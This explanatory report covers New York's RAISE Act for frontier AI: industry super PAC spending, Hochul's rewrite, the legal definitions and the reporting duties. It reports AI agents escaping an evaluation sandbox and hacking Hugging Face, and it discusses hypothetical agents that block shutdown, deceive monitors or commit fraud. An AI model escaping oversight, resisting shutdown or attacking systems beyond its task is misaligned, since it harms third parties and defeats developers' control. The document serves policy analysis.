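The campaign against Bores himself was far more expensive, and super PACs paid for most of it. Super PACs are political committees that can raise unlimited money from people, companies and unions to support or oppose candidates, but they may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

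Leading the Future, the largest AI industry super PAC in this fight, had raised $75.1 million for the 2026 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, the data company where Bores once worked, also backed it. The super PAC funds two affiliates, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones.

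In October 2025, Bores entered the race to succeed retiring congressman Jerrold Nadler in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future announced in November that it would oppose him. In December, while Hochul was still considering the bill, the group launched an advertisement that accused the RAISE Act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Lapowsky suggested in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that an ad so long before the June primary might also have been meant to influence Hochul.

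Leading the Future justified its campaign by arguing that Congress should set one national framework, because state laws would slow American companies and help China. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY* (Janssen, 2026) quotes the network as saying that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the network wanted to show Congress that regulating AI companies leads to "complete political destruction".

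The spending records give Cass's account some support. Bores was the only candidate Think Big opposed, and he accounted for 43 percent of its spending, according to figures in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). The next candidate on its list, whom it supported, accounted for less than 8 percent. But the network may simply have thought Bores would be an unusually effective advocate in Congress for laws it disliked.

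### How much each side spent

Other parts of the AI industry supported Bores. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants federal AI rules but opposes overriding state laws until those rules are strong enough. Jobs and Democracy PAC, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC accounted for most of the spending in support of him by early June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Employees also gave directly to his campaign, including $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was funding the other side.

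Published totals differ mainly because spending rose sharply in the last weeks. The June 17 figures come from an Associated Press report, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

| Date of count | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2026 | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Transformer |
| 17 June 2026 | Over $7 million | Over $10 million | Brown and colleagues |
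| 1 December 2026 | $8.16 million | – | Transformer |

Some reports attribute the opposing money to Leading the Future and others to Think Big, but it is the same money. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million in support of Bores by 17 June. If all of it was spent on top of the $10 million, Bores's supporters spent at least $13.5 million. Leading the Future put the supporters' spending at $21 million, about twice what the Associated Press had counted a week earlier.

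### The June 2026 primary

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the Democratic primary on 23 June, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026).

The side that spent more lost, so it is hard to attribute the result to money alone. The attacks made Bores nationally known, but they may still have hurt him, and he might have done worse without the groups supporting him.

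Voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates. Lasher had worked for Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both endorsed him, as did many of the district's influential Democratic clubs, according to Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*. George Conway, a former Republican lawyer, ran on holding President Trump to account, Nina Schwalbe ran on public health, and Jack Schlossberg was a member of the Kennedy family.

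The result is even weaker evidence of how voters viewed the RAISE Act, because they were not choosing between a legislator who had voted for it and one who had voted against it. By the reported figures, no Assembly Democrat voted against the bill in June 2025, so Lasher either supported it or did not vote.

The campaign could still discourage other politicians, who may remember mainly that the sponsor of an AI law faced $8 million in attacks and lost. But it did not stop Illinois lawmakers from advancing their audit bill.

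## Governor Hochul's rewrite and the definition now in law

### The December 2025 negotiations

In the second week of December 2025, Hochul's office sent lawmakers a draft that crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with text from SB 53, the AI transparency law that California had enacted in September. Lapowsky first reported the draft, citing two people who had read it. City & State's reporters saw a copy, and *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* described the new text as almost word for word the same as California's.

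The draft removed the deployment ban and the rules on distilled models. It covered companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, whatever they spent on computing. It gave developers 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $1 million. Large developers already had to follow these rules in California, so the main practical change would have been to let New York's attorney general punish them too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing this draft and vetoing the bill.

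The sponsors had wanted a stronger law than California's, and legislative leaders would not accept a copy of California's law. Lawmakers understood the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Three people who knew about the talks told City & State that neither side seemed willing to compromise, and a veto looked likely if this was Hochul's final offer. She had until 19 December to decide.

### The fundraisers and Hochul's reasons

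Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway had each recently held a fundraiser for Hochul. Conway had opposed the bill for months and was backing Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Bores. Tech:NYC had said publicly it wanted the bill to look more like California's law.

But the bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul. Bores raised $250,000 at a fundraiser, according to Lapowsky, and some of Dayen's sources thought the governor had delayed acting on the bill so she could collect donations from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

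The timing doesn't show that the money changed the draft, though it looks bad. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and the draft did not reflect those preferences. That makes it less likely that the group dictated the text, though Hochul may still have wanted to please the industry in general.

Hochul justified the rewrite by saying that New York and California should have one standard. In a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI With Transparency & Reporting*, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, had argued that matching laws in the two states would amount to a national standard. This is a good reason to use the same definitions and paperwork in both states, but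 a weaker reason to drop the deployment ban, since no California rule conflicted with it.

### What the sponsors won back

Hochul did move in the end. She signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. By then the sponsors had won several changes to her draft, which City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) and the sponsors' own press release describe:

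- developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must do so once they reasonably believe that one has occurred;
- their safety plans must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, where Hochul's draft asked only how they approached them;
- a new state office, which developers pay for, can write rules;
- fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. It is stronger than SB 53 on all four of these points. But SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out, and New York's law does not. (Cooley, a law firm, blames the rewrite for removing that protection and the outside audits. In fact, lawmakers had dropped both before the June vote.)

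The sponsors failed to restore the deployment ban or the test based on computing costs. A company that has raised billions from investors but earns little, or a foreign developer with revenue below $500 million, can therefore train a very powerful model and avoid the law's heaviest duties.

The replacement Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 omits one detail of the December agreement. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, she said that if an outsider had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. The reporting section doesn't include this provision, but it doesn't stop a developer from describing those limits.

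### The two definitions compared

The enacted law replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", a term from SB 53. The wording is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026).

| Element | June 2025 bill: critical harm | Enacted law: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the term describes | A harm | A "foreseeable and material risk" of a harm |
| Victims | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
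| Damage | At least $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting falls in the value of shares |
| Single incident | Not required | Required |
| Causal link | Developer's activities "caused or materially enabled" the harm | Developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A frontier model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing one |
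| Crimes | Penal Law crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus any cyberattack |
| Human involvement | "no meaningful human intervention" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Which model acts | Any AI model | A frontier model |
| Loss of control | Not a separate category | Covers a frontier model "evading the control" of its developer or user |
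| Intervening human | Harm counts only under three conditions | No conditions, but the developer may argue that someone else was responsible |

The enacted law also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

The lower casualty threshold broadens the definition, since a disaster that kills 60 people can now qualify, but the single-incident rule narrows it. Under the June 2025 bill, a court could have added many small thefts together to reach $1 billion. A developer can now argue that each theft was a separate incident, and the law does not define "incident". A court would probably treat the hypothetical $1.2 billion fraud as a single incident, even though it emptied 40,000 accounts, because one agent ran one scheme for nine days.

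The new wording on human involvement also narrows the autonomous-conduct clause. The June 2025 version covered an agent that an employee monitored without intervening. The enacted version probably does not, if the monitoring was meaningful. A company could take its agents' conduct outside the clause by assigning someone to monitor them, even if that person failed to stop a crime. An employee who watches 500 agents at once and understands none of them is hardly providing meaningful supervision, but a court would have to decide where meaningful supervision begins.

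### Theft, extortion and the crimes left out

The list of crimes comes from California and fits New York's criminal law awkwardly. New York has no general crime called theft. Article 155 of its Penal Law calls stealing "larceny", which includes embezzlement, obtaining property by false pretenses, and extortion, whereas California treats theft and extortion as separate crimes.

The mismatch probably matters little. A court would likely read "theft" and "extortion" as the corresponding kinds of larceny, because otherwise the words would have no effect in New York. The clause would still cover the trading agent's fraud.

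The crimes missing from the list matter more, and they include arson, kidnapping, manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant ignores a danger it has detected to meet a production target, and 120 people die. A human who did this would probably be guilty of manslaughter. The June 2025 bill would have covered these deaths because it counted reckless crimes, but murder is the only homicide crime the enacted clause names. The attorney general could try calling the agent's conduct assault, since New York's assault law covers some reckless injuries, but it would be strange for the law to cover reckless injuries and not reckless killings.

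The comparison with a human criminal does not apply to cyberattacks, so nobody has to work out what an imaginary human would have intended. This also closes the June 2025 bill's gap for computer crimes that require only knowledge. But the law does not define "cyberattack", so it is unclear whether an agent that looks around a computer system without permission has carried one out. The state-of-mind problem remains for murder, assault, extortion and theft.

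The category for evading control makes up for some of what the rewrite removed. It requires neither a crime nor a lack of supervision. If the chemical plant's operators tried to shut the agent down and it blocked them, the deaths would count as critical harm even if they were accidental. The June 2025 bill required developers to test whether a model could escape control, but a disaster after such an escape was critical harm only if it also involved a weapon or a crime.

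### What the definition now triggers

The duties fall on two groups. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The full text published by the New York State Senate requires large frontier developers to:

- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess catastrophic risk, reduce it, consider it when deciding on a release, and manage it when they use their own models internally;
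- send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that internal use, normally every three months;
- file a disclosure statement that identifies their main owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the new office's costs.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

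All of them must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), these reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The public will see only anonymized totals, in yearly reports starting in 2028.

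The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). These fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this section. For a company large enough to be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The section also omits the court orders that the June 2025 bill allowed, which were the attorney general's clearest way to keep a dangerous model off the market.

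With the deployment ban gone, the nearest thing to a limit on releases is what a developer promises in its own framework. A company violates the law if it releases a model above the level of danger it promised not to exceed. But the company chooses that level and can raise it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

In the $1.2 billion fraud, the developer would have to report the theft. The attorney general could fine it for failing to report, but otherwise only for a broken promise, a false statement or a missing document. The June 2025 bill would have allowed a fine for inadequate safeguards alone.

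### Testing both texts on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was one of several cases in which agents escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Spangler (2026) mentions these cases in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* as background to New York's preparations. Neither version of the RAISE Act was in force that month, so OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to New York under the Act.

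The break-in was far below both size thresholds, so it was neither critical harm nor a catastrophe under the enacted law. But both texts also require reports of some smaller events.

Under the June 2025 bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the agents' attack on an outside company. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The agents had been asked to show their hacking skills in a test, not to attack an outside company. The failure of the barriers around the test could also have counted as the critical failure of a technical control.

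The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Agents that break into a real company without being asked have shown both the ability and the tendency to do something that would probably be a crime if a human did it. That would have weakened any argument by OpenAI that a test reveals little about how a model behaves in ordinary use. The same conduct against a bank or a hospital could do far more damage.

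Under the enacted law, the answer is much less certain. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

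The break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third kinds, and it was too small to be the second, so only deception could apply. An agent that escapes from a test is being deceptive if it disguises its activity so that monitors miss it, but not if it just finds a gap in a barrier and goes through. OpenAI's duty to report would therefore have depended on how the agents got out and whether they hid what they were doing.

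The law also excuses deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exception probably would not have helped OpenAI, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to find out whether agents will deceive their own developer. A developer could still argue that any test of dangerous abilities qualifies.

An agent can therefore escape its developer's control and attack another company without creating a duty to report, as long as it doesn't hurt or deceive anyone. This is odd in a law that lists evading control as a route to catastrophe. The "reasonable belief" wording that the sponsors won does not close this gap, because it affects how sure a developer must be that an incident happened but leaves the list of incidents unchanged.

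The state might still learn of such an event from the quarterly summaries, because frameworks must cover the risk that models used internally will get around oversight. But a summary could arrive three months after the event and need not describe a particular break-in. The new office could fix this, because the law lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

### Preparing for January 2027

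That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, part of the state's Department of Financial Services. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. Gilman became deputy director, responsible for implementing the RAISE Act.

At the same event, Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. Nine months earlier, she had bargained away the bill's strongest direct safety requirement. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) described the idea as following California's lead. A bipartisan bill in Congress would likewise require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems. New York's enacted law does not require a kill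 switch, and DIGIT probably could not impose one by itself, because its rulemaking power is for implementing a law about disclosure and reporting.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

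Also on 10 November, Hochul announced that the state would open its own center to test frontier AI systems. Spangler (2026) reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that she had first announced the center in January and that donors including Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, gave $30 million for it. The center could give New York evidence that does not come from developers. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to hand over unreleased models, so the center may have to rely on their cooperation or test models after release.

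A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, to enforce the law. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads it. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also work on chatbot safety, digital scams and intimate images made with AI. In September, James's office had publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development. The portal may partly make up for the law's lack of whistleblower rules, but it does not protect workers from being fired.

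### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national AI policy. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected challengers to argue mainly that the RAISE Act violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, and that it interferes with interstate commerce by in effect controlling how companies manage their models nationwide.

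Hochul's rewrite weakens the complaint about conflicting state rules by matching California. But the law now consists mostly of compulsory publication and reporting, which may leave it more exposed to the First Amendment argument than the deployment ban was, because a ban on releasing a dangerous product does not compel speech.

The order does not cancel any state law. Cooley advised companies to keep complying with the New York and California laws until Congress or the courts act. The White House urged Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. In September, a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

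By October, Illinois had joined California and New York in regulating frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law allows for federal rules that add to state law instead of replacing it. If DIGIT determines that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as New York's, developers can follow that rule and send the state copies of their reports.

The main proposal in Congress was the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to reject it. In mid-November, six weeks before New York's law was due to take effect, the federal proposal was still a discussion draft that nobody had introduced.
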